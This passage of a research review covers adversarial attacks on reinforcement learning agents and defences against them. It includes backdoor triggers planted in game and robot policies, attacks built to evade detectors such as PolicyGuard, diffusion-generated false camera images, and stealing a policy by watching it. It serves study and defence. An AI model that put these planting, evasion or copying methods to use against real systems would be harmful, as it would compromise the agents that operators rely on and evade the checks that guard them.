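The attacker here controls the whole training process, because the victim has outsourced training or downloads a finished policy. The attacker first trains an agent to lose as quickly as possible, by reversing its reward and adding a penalty for every step. The attacker then records games in which a normal agent plays to win until the opponent performs the trigger, after which the losing agent takes over. Finally, the attacker trains one neural network to imitate both agents. The network has a memory, so it can keep losing after the trigger has ended.

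The trigger was standing still for a short time. Wang, Javed and colleagues also tested whether retraining the victim on 1,000 normal games would remove the backdoor:

| Game | Victim wins, no trigger | Victim wins, trigger | Victim wins, trigger, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, four-legged | 49.9% | 23.8% | 39.0% |
| Run to Goal, humanoid | 47.1% | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% | 23.8% |
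| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 22.5% |

Retraining helped in three games but did not remove the backdoor in any, probably because the trigger rarely occurs in normal play. The backdoor's effect also differed between games in a way the win rates don't show. In the humanoid version of Run to Goal, 69.3% of triggered games ended in a tie and the victim lost fewer games than usual, so the backdoor lowered its win rate by causing more ties, not more losses.

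This attack poisoned a far larger share of the training data than the Atari attacks did. In the four-legged game, the victim still won 44.2% of triggered games when 10% of the data was poisoned, and 26.0% when 40% was. An attacker who runs the whole training process has less need to keep the poisoned share small.

*Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) requires less access. The attacker supplies a ready-made agent for the victim to train with, and plants the backdoor through that agent's legitimate moves, without changing the victim's observations or rewards. Any opponent who knows the trigger can use it later. A small additional network decides when to do so by maximising

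opponent's expected return − p × expected number of steps spent on the trigger

The penalty p makes the opponent use the trigger sparingly, which lowers the risk of detection.

### A backdoor in a real robot

Most research on backdoors in RL has used simulations. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested them on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Its policy used a camera and a LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser. An attacker can put a printed patch on the floor in the camera's view, but the patch does not change the LiDAR readings. The policy therefore receives the same trigger with many different LiDAR readings.

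They trained the robot's policy in a simulator, poisoned 5% of the steps, and then ran it on the real robot. Their own attack uses a diffusion model to generate a range of patches, so that the policy learns to respond to all of them. It also varies the brightness and size of the patches, and poisons the steps that most influence learning. They compared it with TrojDRL, SleeperNets and BadRL. BadRL, by Cui and co-authors, also chooses which steps to poison. PPO and TRPO in the table are standard training algorithms.

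| Attack | Reached goal, no trigger (PPO) | Obeyed trigger (PPO) | Obeyed trigger (TRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 11.9% |
| Huang, Ye and colleagues | 89.1% | 83.5% | 76.3% |

SleeperNets came last in the robot tests, although it had succeeded every time in six simulated tasks. In an Atari game, the agent observes only the screen, and the attacker can put identical pixels in the same place every time. A success rate near 100% there shows that an agent can learn a trigger, but it is weak evidence of how reliably the trigger would work through a camera and alongside other sensors. The robot results don't show that real machines are safe, however, since the new attack usually worked.

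It is less clear that the LiDAR caused the older attacks to fail, because the real camera also introduced changes in lighting, distance and angle, and the study did not include a camera-only robot. The patch's appearance matters, since the new attack's success rate fell from 83.5% to 56.7% without the variations in brightness and size. It fell to 43.4% with a single fixed patch instead of a range.

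The comparison may also have favoured the new attack. Huang, Ye and colleagues describe an attacker who can only add triggers to training images and cannot change the reward. But their training procedure also adjusts the policy directly towards the target behaviour, which requires control of the training. SleeperNets works by changing rewards, so an attacker who cannot change them could not use it as designed.

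### Defences that look for the trigger

Kiourti and colleagues tested their own backdoors against defences designed for image classifiers. One defence looks for poisoned training examples that form a separate cluster inside the network, but only 0.025% of the data was poisoned, too little to form a cluster. Another, Neural Cleanse, searches for a small pattern that makes a network choose the same output every time. It found something close to the real trigger patch when the backdoor had one target action, but failed when the patch made the agent act at random.

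In 2022, Bharti and co-authors proposed a defence that removes the trigger without identifying it. The defender records observations from a clean environment, finds the directions in which they normally vary, and projects every new observation onto those directions before it reaches the policy. For example, if a corner of the screen is always black in clean games, the projection turns a bright patch there black again. The method comes with a proof and needs no retraining, but it depends on having clean observations and on the trigger differing from normal variation.

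SHINE, by Yuan and co-authors (2024), reconstructs the trigger and then retrains the policy to ignore it. It therefore needs access to the policy's weights, which a company that buys a finished agent may not have.

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches for the trigger without access to the agent's weights. The defender has a simulator and can observe the agent's behaviour. A tree search tries sequences of moves by an opponent and records how much each sequence reduces the agent's reward. It then tries more moves similar to the most damaging ones, while still testing some at random. The defender replays the worst sequences to check that they reliably cause a failure.

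Against BackdooRL-style backdoors, Plan2Cleanse's search found a trigger in 99.7% of runs with humanoids and 94.6% with four-legged robots. PolicyCleanse, an earlier method that trains an opponent to find the trigger, found one in 60.9% and 59.5% of runs, respectively. Random moves found one in 58.6% of runs with four-legged robots, almost as often as PolicyCleanse. The hardest test was a simulated mobile phone network whose backdoor rarely responded to its trigger. There, Plan2Cleanse succeeded in 73.5% of runs and PolicyCleanse in 12.1%.

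The search looks for any sequence that makes the agent fail, so in principle it could also find weaknesses that nobody planted. Chen and colleagues found no triggers in clean agents, but each run of their search lasted at most 1,000 games. Gleave and colleagues had already defeated clean agents by training an attacker for much longer. A buyer would want to know about either kind of weakness, though only a planted one suggests a dishonest supplier.

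Plan2Cleanse can also protect an agent in use. When an opponent's move resembles a known trigger, the defence simulates several responses and picks the best. This raised the humanoid's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%, but each replacement action took about 2,000 simulated steps. With four-legged robots, the win rate reached only 31.3%, compared with 40.3% after retraining with PolicyCleanse.

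### Defences that watch the agent

Two other methods from 2026 monitor the agent's behaviour instead of reconstructing the trigger. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, compare the probability of each action with its average in clean runs:

drift = ½ × Σ [(pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ]²

Here pₖ is the current probability of action k, and μₖ and σₖ are its mean and standard deviation in clean runs. If an agent's probability of braking has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in clean runs, a rise to 0.5 adds ½ × 3² = 4.5 to the drift. After five high scores in a row, BehaviorGuard replaces the agent's action half the time with the most common action at that point in clean runs.

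In the Atari game Seaquest, this raised the score under attack from 141 to 1,656, almost the same as without the trigger. Yu and colleagues also tested an attack that kept its rewards within the normal range, as adversarial inception does. BehaviorGuard recovered all of the performance lost to this attack, compared with 72% for SHINE. BehaviorGuard needs new clean runs when conditions change, and Yu and colleagues left to future work the case of attackers who deliberately keep the drift low.

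*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) fits a Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, to 20,000 clean episodes. The model gives a high uncertainty score to combinations of state and action unlike those in its data. It needs whole episodes, so PolicyGuard completes a game in progress with endings from recorded games. PolicyGuard can therefore assess each step immediately, whereas SHINE has to wait for the end of the episode.

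PolicyGuard scores a randomly chosen triggered step higher than a randomly chosen normal step about 86% of the time. It performed similarly when the backdoor was a separate program that took over when the trigger appeared, whereas several older defences did no better than chance against that kind of backdoor. Wang, Javed and colleagues had rejected this backdoor design because a victim who could read the code would notice the separate program, but a victim who can only query the agent would not.

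Guo and Huang also tested an attacker who knew about PolicyGuard and chose backdoor actions that looked normal to it. The agent did not learn the backdoor until the attacker had poisoned more than 40% of the data, and by then it played noticeably worse and its uncertainty scores were high.

False alarms are a bigger problem. Against adversarial inception in Pong, PolicyGuard caught 75.3% of triggered steps and wrongly flagged 10.1% of normal ones. If one step in 1,000 contained a trigger, there would be about 134 false alarms for every correct one. At the same false alarm rate, a car that acts ten times a second would have about one false alarm per second.

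### Conflicting tests of the same defences

Chen and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both tested Bharti's defence on Breakout, along with BIRD, another method that retrains the policy. Their results differ widely:

| Breakout score | Chen and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger, no defence | 22.9 | 445.3 |
| Trigger, no defence | 16.3 | 33.1 |
| Trigger, Bharti's defence | 21.5 | 220.7 |
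| Trigger, BIRD | 19.9 | 404.0 |
| Trigger, the paper's own defence | 20.5 | 517.8 |

Bharti's defence recovered 94% of the normal score in Chen and colleagues' test and 50% in Yu and colleagues' test, where it also halved the score when there was no trigger. The two teams' scores are on very different scales, so they probably used different agents or scoring rules. The backdoor in Chen and colleagues' test was also weak, since the agent kept 71% of its normal score without any defence.

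SHINE's results are also hard to compare. Chen and colleagues used its official code and exchanged emails with its first author, but could not reproduce the published performance. Yu and colleagues got strong results with it, including a Breakout score of 570.9 under attack, which was higher than their own method's. SHINE took 6.75 hours in their tests, compared with 35 minutes for BehaviorGuard.

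The three defence papers from 2026 used only simulations. The TurtleBot3 results are a reason to test these defences on real robots, because changes in lighting and sensor readings could also make normal behaviour look suspicious.

### Is research on backdoors growing faster than the rest?

The papers above and their bibliographies include at least four attack papers on backdoors in conventional RL agents from 2019 to 2021 (1.3 a year) and twelve from 2022 to 2025 (3 a year). The first defence designed for RL was Bharti's in 2022. There were six by the end of 2024, and three more followed in 2026.

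The survey by Demontis and colleagues, by contrast, lists fewer attack papers of all kinds after 2021 than before. But that comparison exaggerates the difference, because backdoor specialists are more likely to cite new backdoor papers than a general survey is to include new attack papers.

Research on poisoned human feedback is a fairer comparison, since its count also comes from specialist bibliographies. That count rose from zero before 2023 to at least twelve papers from 2023 to 2025, when about ten papers on backdoors in conventional agents appeared. Research on backdoors has grown, but the evidence doesn't show that it grew fastest. The two groups also overlap, because some attacks on human feedback, such as Rando and Tramèr's secret-word attack, plant backdoors.

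## Which defences received the most papers, and how well do they hold?

Adversarial training, in which an agent practises against simulated attacks, is the most common defence for RL agents. It appears in 18 of the 35 defence papers in the revised survey by Demontis and colleagues. Their table of defences has 37 rows because two papers appear twice.

| Technique | Papers | Papers on altered observations |
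|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 18 | 12 |
| Detecting or cleaning corrupted data | 10 | 6 |
| Regularisation (a penalty added during training) | 8 | 7 |
| Game theory | 3 | 1 |
| Distillation (one network learns from another) | 2 | 2 |
| Ensemble (several agents decide together) | 1 | 0 |
| Total without double counting | 35 | 23 |

Research on defences concentrates on observations even more than research on attacks does. In the table as published, 23 of the 37 defence rows concern observations, compared with about 23 of the 54 attack rows. Rewards, actions and the environment have five defence rows each.

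The categories are rough. Demontis and colleagues describe game-theoretic defences as a form of adversarial training, and merging the two categories would give 21 papers. They have no category for certified defences, which come with a proved limit on the harm an attack can do, so two of these, CROP and CAMP, appear under regularisation. The last column above counts the misfiled 2020 defence by Zhang and co-authors under observations.

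The survey also omits several well-known methods, including six discussed in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*: WocaR and CAR-DQN (regularisation), GRAD and PROTECTED (game theory), and DMBP and DP-DQN (cleaning). Adversarial training would still come first if these were added. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) also calls it one of the most widely studied kinds of defence. However, the simplest form of adversarial training worked badly.

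### Training on false observations

In the simplest form, which comes from image classification, an attacker alters some of the observations the agent learns from during training. Behzadan and Munir tried this in 2017 by adding altered game screens to an agent's stored experience.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, tested adversarial training under strong attacks. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who studied reward poisoning.) An ordinary agent controlling Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, scored 3,168 without an attack and 733 under the strongest of five attacks. Altering half of the training observations cut these scores to 174 and 42. In the Atari game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, adversarial training lowered the score without an attack from 21 to 10, and the agent still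 lost every point under attack.

One reason may be that the Hopper agent trained against a poor attack. The attack searched for the false observation with the lowest estimated value, which measures how bad the false situation would be if it were real, not how bad the agent's response is in the true situation. For example, a picture of an imminent crash has a very low value, but a car that brakes in response may come to no harm. Zhang and colleagues noted this flaw themselves, and it makes their results stronger evidence against training with weak attacks than against adversarial training in general.

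The method is also harder to use in RL than for classifiers. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* notes that the effects of altered observations build up over a series of decisions. A training attack that is only slightly too strong at each step can therefore ruin the whole episode.

### Penalising a change of action

Zhang and colleagues proposed making the policy less sensitive instead. Let B(s) be the set of false observations that an attacker may show the agent in state s, usually those in which no feature changes by more than ε. For a policy that chooses a continuous action, such as a steering angle, with mean μ(s) and standard deviation σ, they add a penalty during training:

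penalty = ½ Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of [μ(ŝ) − μ(s)]² / σ²

The penalty is large if any allowed observation would change the action much. A weight κ sets how much it counts relative to the agent's ordinary objective. For agents that pick the action with the highest Q, the penalty becomes

penalty = Σₛ max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a\* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*)], −c }

Here a\* is the best action for the true observation and c is a small safety margin.

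The car in the earlier example brakes as long as D = Q(brake) − Q(accelerate) is above zero. An attacker who changed each of 100 features by 0.06 lowered D from 0.5 to −0.1, so the worst case adds 0.1 to the penalty. With c set to 0.1, training can keep reducing the penalty until D is at least 0.1 even in the worst case. If D without an attack stays at 0.5, the size of each weight has to fall from 0.1 to about 0.067 to reach that point.

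A theorem by Zhang and colleagues motivates the penalty. It limits how much value the strongest attacker can take from the agent:

largest loss of value ≤ 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R × (largest change in the action probabilities)

R is the largest possible reward or penalty for one step, and the change is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the changes in each action's probability. At γ = 0.99, the factor in front of the last term is about 19,800R. But no two values can differ by more than 200R, so the theorem is informative only if the attack shifts the action probabilities by less than about 1%. The theorem gives a reason to expect a steadier policy to be safer, but it guarantees little in practice.

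Training also has to find the worst observation in B(s). Zhang and colleagues did this either by a noisy gradient search or by convex relaxation, which calculates an upper limit on the penalty for every allowed observation at once. Both methods add computation during training, but the finished agent runs as fast as an ordinary one.

With the gradient search, the Hopper agent scored 3,523 without an attack and 1,403 under the strongest one. On Humanoid, a simulated robot with a much larger observation, the penalty raised the score from 5,271 to 6,624 without an attack and from 884 to 6,074 under attack. In the Atari game BankHeist, it raised the score under attack from 56 to 1,006, while the score without an attack fell only from 1,308 to 1,245.

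Distillation has a similar aim. Fischer and co-authors first trained a network by ordinary Q-learning, then trained a second network to imitate it even when the observations were altered. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, this agent kept almost its full score under attack in the Atari game Freeway (32.5 of 32.9), but in BankHeist it scored only 239 even without an attack. The attack used on it was weaker, with four steps instead of ten. Qu and co-authors train the imitator without altered examples.

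### Training an attacker alongside the agent

Making a network less sensitive to altered inputs cannot fix every weakness. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* describes an agent that moves on a small grid using a perfect table of values instead of a neural network. An attacker who misreports the agent's position by one square can still lead it into a trap repeatedly. A policy that remembers past observations and actions avoids almost all of this harm, because a single false position misleads it less.

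The paper's method, ATLA, alternates between training the agent and training an attacker. Each stays fixed while the other collects experience, so each update of the agent takes about twice as much experience as in ordinary training. The best version also gives the agent a memory and includes a penalty like Zhang and colleagues'. Each pair of figures below shows the score without an attack, then the lowest score under six kinds of attack. All of these agents learned with PPO.

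| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no defence | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| Penalty only | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

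ATLA alone barely helped in Ant, where each observation has 111 numbers, compared with 11 to 17 in the other tasks. Most of the improvement in Ant came from the penalty, which suggests that the network's sensitivity was the main problem. Memory and the learned attacker helped more in Hopper and Walker2d.

Game-theoretic defences treat the contest as a game and look for the policy with the best worst case:

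maximise over π: minimise over ν: return of π when the attacker uses ν

In Pinto and co-authors' version, the adversary pushes the robot instead of altering its observations. Bukharin and co-authors treat the agent as a leader that anticipates the attacker's response when choosing its policy. According to *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations*, GRAD and PROTECTED could produce more robust policies, but they require a lot of computation and do not scale to images.

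### Guarantees for a single decision

It is easy to prove how large an attack the car above can withstand. Changing every feature by ε lowers D by at most 10ε, because the weights' absolute values sum to 10. The car therefore keeps braking under any attack with ε below 0.5 / 10 = 0.05.

Certification methods for neural networks calculate the range of possible values at each layer and pass it to the next. The ranges usually become wider than necessary, so a method may fail to certify a decision that no attack could change. Zhang and colleagues used this approach on a Pong agent they had trained by gradient search. The agent scored a perfect 21 with and without an attack, but they could certify none of its actions.

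Smoothing, the method behind CROP, avoids this layer-by-layer calculation. The agent adds random noise to many copies of an observation and averages the action values over them. If q₁ and q₂ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the decision cannot change under any attack whose length is less than

r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of an attack is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. The formula holds because an attack of length r can lower the first term in the brackets by at most r/σ and raise the second by at most r/σ.

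Suppose σ is 0.1, q₁ is 0.8 and q₂ is 0.6. The certified limit r is then about 0.029. The Atari observations described earlier contain 28,224 numbers, so a change of one brightness level (1/255) in each has a length of 0.66, about 22 times the limit. Certifying against that change with the same q₁ and q₂ would take noise with a standard deviation of about 2.2, more than twice the distance from black to white, which would hide the picture. CAMP, from 2025, is a training method meant to increase the certified limit.

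A certificate for one decision also gives little information about the whole episode, because one wrong action may cause a crash or do no harm. Some newer work therefore certifies the return, including *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, from September 2026.

### Checking or reconstructing the observation

Other defences leave the policy unchanged and check what it observes. Lin and co-authors' 2017 detector predicts the next video frame from earlier ones, then compares the actions the agent would choose for the predicted and received frames. If the actions differ too much, the agent can act on the predicted frame instead. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen detect altered observations by measuring the curvature of the policy's cost function around each observation. Majadas and co-authors group normal transitions into clusters and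 flag new transitions that fit none of them.

DMBP and DP-DQN use diffusion models to reconstruct the true state from a history of observations. DP-DQN combines this with a pessimistic policy, which chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is best.

Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, examined how pessimism protects an agent. Their agent keeps a set M of true states that are consistent with everything it has observed and done:

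chosen action = the a that maximises [min over m in M ∩ B(ŝ) of Q(m, a)]

Suppose a car's sensor reports a gap of 20 metres to the vehicle ahead, and an attacker can falsify the reading by up to 5 metres. The true gap is then between 15 and 25 metres. If the car's earlier observations and movements imply a gap of 12 to 18 metres, the gap must be between 15 and 18 metres. Keeping its speed may be best at 18 metres but cause a collision at 15, so the car brakes.

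The original method used this worst-case rule both to update the agent in training and to choose its actions in use. Venkatesh and colleagues tested each part separately on two grid tasks and CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a cart. Most of the protection came from using the rule to choose actions. Agents trained under attack without the rule in either part did about as well as standard Q-learning. Worst-case updates brought a smaller gain on the simpler grid and no measurable gain on the other grid.

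Each decision requires a search over possible states, so developers cannot avoid this computation by training an agent pessimistically and then running it in the ordinary way. For CartPole, Venkatesh and colleagues checked 16 points, one for each combination of two values for its four measurements. The same scheme would need 2²⁸²²⁴ points for an Atari observation. Venkatesh and colleagues also gave the agent an exact model of how CartPole and the continuous grid behave, which an agent on a real road would not have.

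Demontis and colleagues consider defences that check observations less practical for driving, because the checks can slow a car's response. Penalties and distillation add no computation in use. Both add some in training, contrary to what Demontis and colleagues say, because Zhang and colleagues' penalty needs extra calculation at every training step and distillation needs a second network.

### Scores under the same attacks

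Papers test defences against different attacks, so their results are hard to compare. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (December 2025) retrained several defences on the same four tasks, with 17 agents for each method. It also introduced a new method, BARPO. The table gives the score without an attack, then the lowest score under six attacks.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
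|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no defence | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| Pure worst-case training | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| Zhang and colleagues' penalty | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| RADIAL | 3,254 / 993 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
| WocaR | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
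| BARPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

RADIAL uses certified bounds to calculate its penalty, and WocaR estimates the worst return an agent could get under attack. BARPO trains the agent against a milder attacker that tries to change the agent's action probabilities as much as possible instead of minimising its return. It also mixes in some ordinary training.

BARPO scored highest under attack in all four tasks, though only narrowly in Hopper. The strongest attack still reduced its ordinary score by 34% to 64%.

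The percentage of its score that an agent loses under attack can be a misleading measure of robustness. In Ant, pure worst-case training lost less than 4%, by far the smallest loss in the table, but only because its ordinary score was so low. BARPO lost 44% and still scored 1.7 times as much under attack as pure worst-case training did.

How much a defence lowers an agent's ordinary score also varies between studies. In HalfCheetah, the penalty cut that score by 49% in the ATLA paper's tests but by only 5% here. The undefended agents scored 7,117 in the ATLA tests and 5,048 here, so the training set-up probably accounts for part of the gap.

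### Defences that failed against stronger attacks

Test results depend heavily on which attacks the testers use. In Walker2d, the agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty scored 4,875 without an attack and at least 4,833 under random noise and two of the simpler attacks. ATLA's learned attacker cut the score to 3,356, and a later attack, PA-AD, cut it to 997. PA-AD learns which way to push the policy, then uses the gradient to find an observation that pushes it that way.

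PA-AD also defeated ATLA, whose best agent in Ant scored 3,765 under the strongest earlier attack but only 220 under PA-AD. An agent trained against PA-AD scored 2,986. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* similarly concludes that early robust methods did not withstand stronger attacks.

All these attacks stay within the limit ε that the defences were designed for. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations* (November 2025) drops that limit with an attack called SHIFT. SHIFT uses a diffusion model trained on ordinary play to generate a realistic next image, and steers the generation towards an image that will make the agent choose a bad action. Another network checks that the image still looks normal.

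SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O keeps to the true history but changes an important detail, such as removing a pedestrian from a crossing. SHIFT-I shows the agent a consistent but imaginary history, for instance one in which the car has already passed the crossing.

The table gives scores in Freeway and in AirSim, a driving simulator, when SHIFT attacked every step. Without an attack, the undefended agent scored 34.1 in Freeway and 40.3 in AirSim.

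| Agent | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I | AirSim, SHIFT-O | AirSim, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues' penalty | 19.4 | 19.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| WocaR | 20.2 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | 10.2 | 15.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | 21.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | 22.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

The paper's claim that SHIFT breaks all known defences is close to true in Pong, where almost every defended agent scored between −20 and −21, and in AirSim under SHIFT-I, where no defended agent did better than the undefended one. The claim is too strong for Freeway, where several defences kept more than half of the ordinary score. In AirSim under SHIFT-O, agents using the two defences that reconstruct the true state also scored roughly twice as much as the undefended agent.

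SHIFT shows why a limit on pixel changes poorly describes what an attacker might do. Against DP-DQN in Freeway, raising PA-AD's limit from 1/255 to 15/255 lowered the score only from 30.8 to 29.0, because the larger changes add visible noise but leave the objects in place. SHIFT-O lowered the score to 21.8, and by a standard measure of similarity its images were closer to the originals than even those from the 1/255 attacks. Removing a pedestrian changes a few pixels a great deal, so a certificate for small changes to every pixel does not cover it.

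However, SHIFT requires a powerful attacker who knows the policy and its defences, can see the true state, and can replace the camera image in real time. A single genuine image could also expose SHIFT-I's false history.

### The price of caution

Critics of worst-case training argue that it makes agents too cautious. In the four tasks above, it cut the ordinary score by 32% to 72%. A very strong penalty has a similar effect. In the ATLA paper's tests on Hopper, the largest penalty reduced the ordinary score to 1,436. Venkatesh and colleagues found that their pessimistic agent was also too cautious on the simpler grid when there was no attacker. Its set of possible states rarely narrowed to one, so it kept guarding against dangers that did not exist.

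Whether this price is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. If an attacker interferes in a share p of episodes, the average score is

(1 − p) × ordinary score + p × score under attack

With the HalfCheetah figures, pure worst-case training beats no defence only if p is above 74%, while BARPO does so once p is above about 6%. But averages can understate the value of a defence, because a car's owner would accept many slightly slower journeys to avoid one crash.

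Supporters of robust training reply that caution is not inevitable, since the penalty improved ordinary performance on Humanoid. There is also a theoretical reply. Zhang and colleagues had proved that there may be no policy that is best in every state under attack, but Li and co-authors later showed that if false observations never change which action is best, the policy that is best without an attacker is also the most robust.

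On this view, the difficulty lies in finding that policy. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness* argues that training against the strongest attackers gets stuck at safe but poor policies. In an example with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies ended up at one of these poor policies. BARPO's milder attacker is meant to prevent this, and BARPO's scores support the explanation.

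The theoretical reply does not cover an attack like SHIFT-O, which can remove a pedestrian from the image the car receives. The best action given that image is to drive on, even though the pedestrian is still in the street and the car should brake.

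## Which gaps named in 2021 have closed, and which remain?

In 2021, Huang and colleagues noted a shortage of research on sensing attacks, actuation attacks, jamming and defences. Demontis and colleagues later named further gaps: privacy, multi-agent systems, attackers who know little about their victim, agents that model their environment, tests outside simulation, and consistent evaluation. In the table below, "narrowed" means researchers have made progress but an important part of the problem is unsolved.

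| Gap | Named in | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing attacks | 2021 | Closed | At least twelve papers on test-time attacks existed by 2021, and this is now the largest group |
| Actuation attacks | 2021 | Narrowed | Proofs and experiments exist, but few papers |
| Jamming and delay | 2021 | Open | Scattered papers, and no category in the main recent surveys |
| Defences | 2021 | Narrowed | At least 35 papers, but newer attacks defeat many of the methods |
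| Privacy | Later survey | Narrowed | Several attacks and a few defences |
| Several agents | Later survey | Narrowed | 12 of 54 attack entries, but only 5 of 37 defence entries |
| Black-box attacks | Later survey | Narrowed | Attacks on several signals work, but most still assume more knowledge |
| Agents that model their environment | Later survey | Open | A few attacks, mostly on very small problems |
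| Tests outside simulation | Later survey | Open | Tests on a small robot in 2026, but no defence tested on a real car |
| Shared evaluation | Later survey | Open | No agreed victims, attacks or limits |

Surveys are not always reliable about what research is missing. Huang and colleagues overlooked most of the early work on sensing. Demontis and colleagues write that there are still no defences against attacks on availability, which include those that spoil an agent's learning, but their table lists eight papers with such defences, including Banihashem and co-authors' defence against false rewards. Their claims about privacy have the same problem.

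### Copying a policy by watching it

Demontis and colleagues wrongly state that only Chen and co-authors had tried to steal an RL model and that no defence existed. Behzadan and Hsu published such an attack in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019), a year before Chen's team posted theirs. Demontis and colleagues even cite a survey that describes both attacks, *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi and co-authors, 2020). A defence appeared in 2020, and at least two more attacks followed, in 2023 and 2024.

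Behzadan and Hsu recorded up to 5,000 steps of an agent playing the pole-balancing game CartPole. They then trained a copy with an existing method for learning from demonstrations. Part of its training penalises the copy whenever the victim's action does not clearly score highest:

penalty = max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, victim's action)

The margin m(a) is 0 for the victim's action and 0.8 for any other. If the victim pushes left, and the copy assigns a value of 5.0 to left and 4.6 to right, the penalty is (4.6 + 0.8) − 5.0 = 0.4. The penalty reaches zero once left's value is at least 0.8 higher than right's.

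A copy lets a black-box attacker use white-box methods. Behzadan and Hsu computed small alterations that changed the copy's action, then showed the same altered observations to the victim. The table gives the average number of alterations that also changed the victim's action in an episode of 500 steps:

| Victim's training method | Copy made from 1,000 steps | 2,500 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
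| Deep Q-learning | 3.3 | 78.2 | 175.1 |
| A2C | 21.6 | 151.5 | 156.4 |
| PPO | 74.7 | 113.0 | 173.9 |

More observation helped the attacker. In another experiment, an attacker trained with the copy's action values lowered the victim's score by at least 477 of a possible 500 points while interfering about six to eleven times per episode. That result is less informative because Behzadan and Hsu assumed every attempt to change the victim's action would succeed. CartPole also has only two actions, so an attacker hardly needs a copy to know which one is wrong.

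Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, studied an attacker who can run the victim in its normal environment but sees only states and chosen actions. The attacker first trains a classifier to recognise, from a sequence of actions, which family of algorithms produced the victim. The attacker then trains two networks against each other, one to imitate the victim and the other to distinguish the imitation from the original.

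Chen and colleagues used two tests of success:

accuracy: |victim's expected total reward − copy's expected total reward| ≤ δ

fidelity: expected distance between their actions ≤ ξ

A copied model is accurate if it earns the same rewards as the original, and faithful if it behaves the same way. Two cars that reach the same place equally quickly by different roads may earn equal rewards, so a copy can be accurate without being faithful. A competitor who wants a working product needs only accuracy, but fidelity matters more to an attacker who plans to test sensing attacks on the copy before using them on the original. Chen and colleagues reported accuracy of up to 100% and fidelity of up to 97%. Their copies also escaped watermarks, hidden behaviours that owners plant in a model so they can later prove it is theirs.

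Later attacks needed less access or fewer observations. *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers* (2023) assumes the attacker has some information about the problem the controller was designed to solve. The attacker uses it to prepare many candidate controllers in advance, then watches the real one briefly to see which candidates fit. In *Stealthy Imitation* (2024), Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz copied policies without access to the victim's environment or knowledge of the range of inputs the victim accepts, and also proposed a countermeasure.

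The 2020 defence, from *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel, 2020), trains a group of policies that all perform almost optimally but whose combined demonstrations teach an imitator a bad policy. For example, some policies might pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, so that an imitator that averages them drives into it. The protection seems to depend on the imitator mixing the demonstrations, so an attacker who could tell the policies apart might copy just one.

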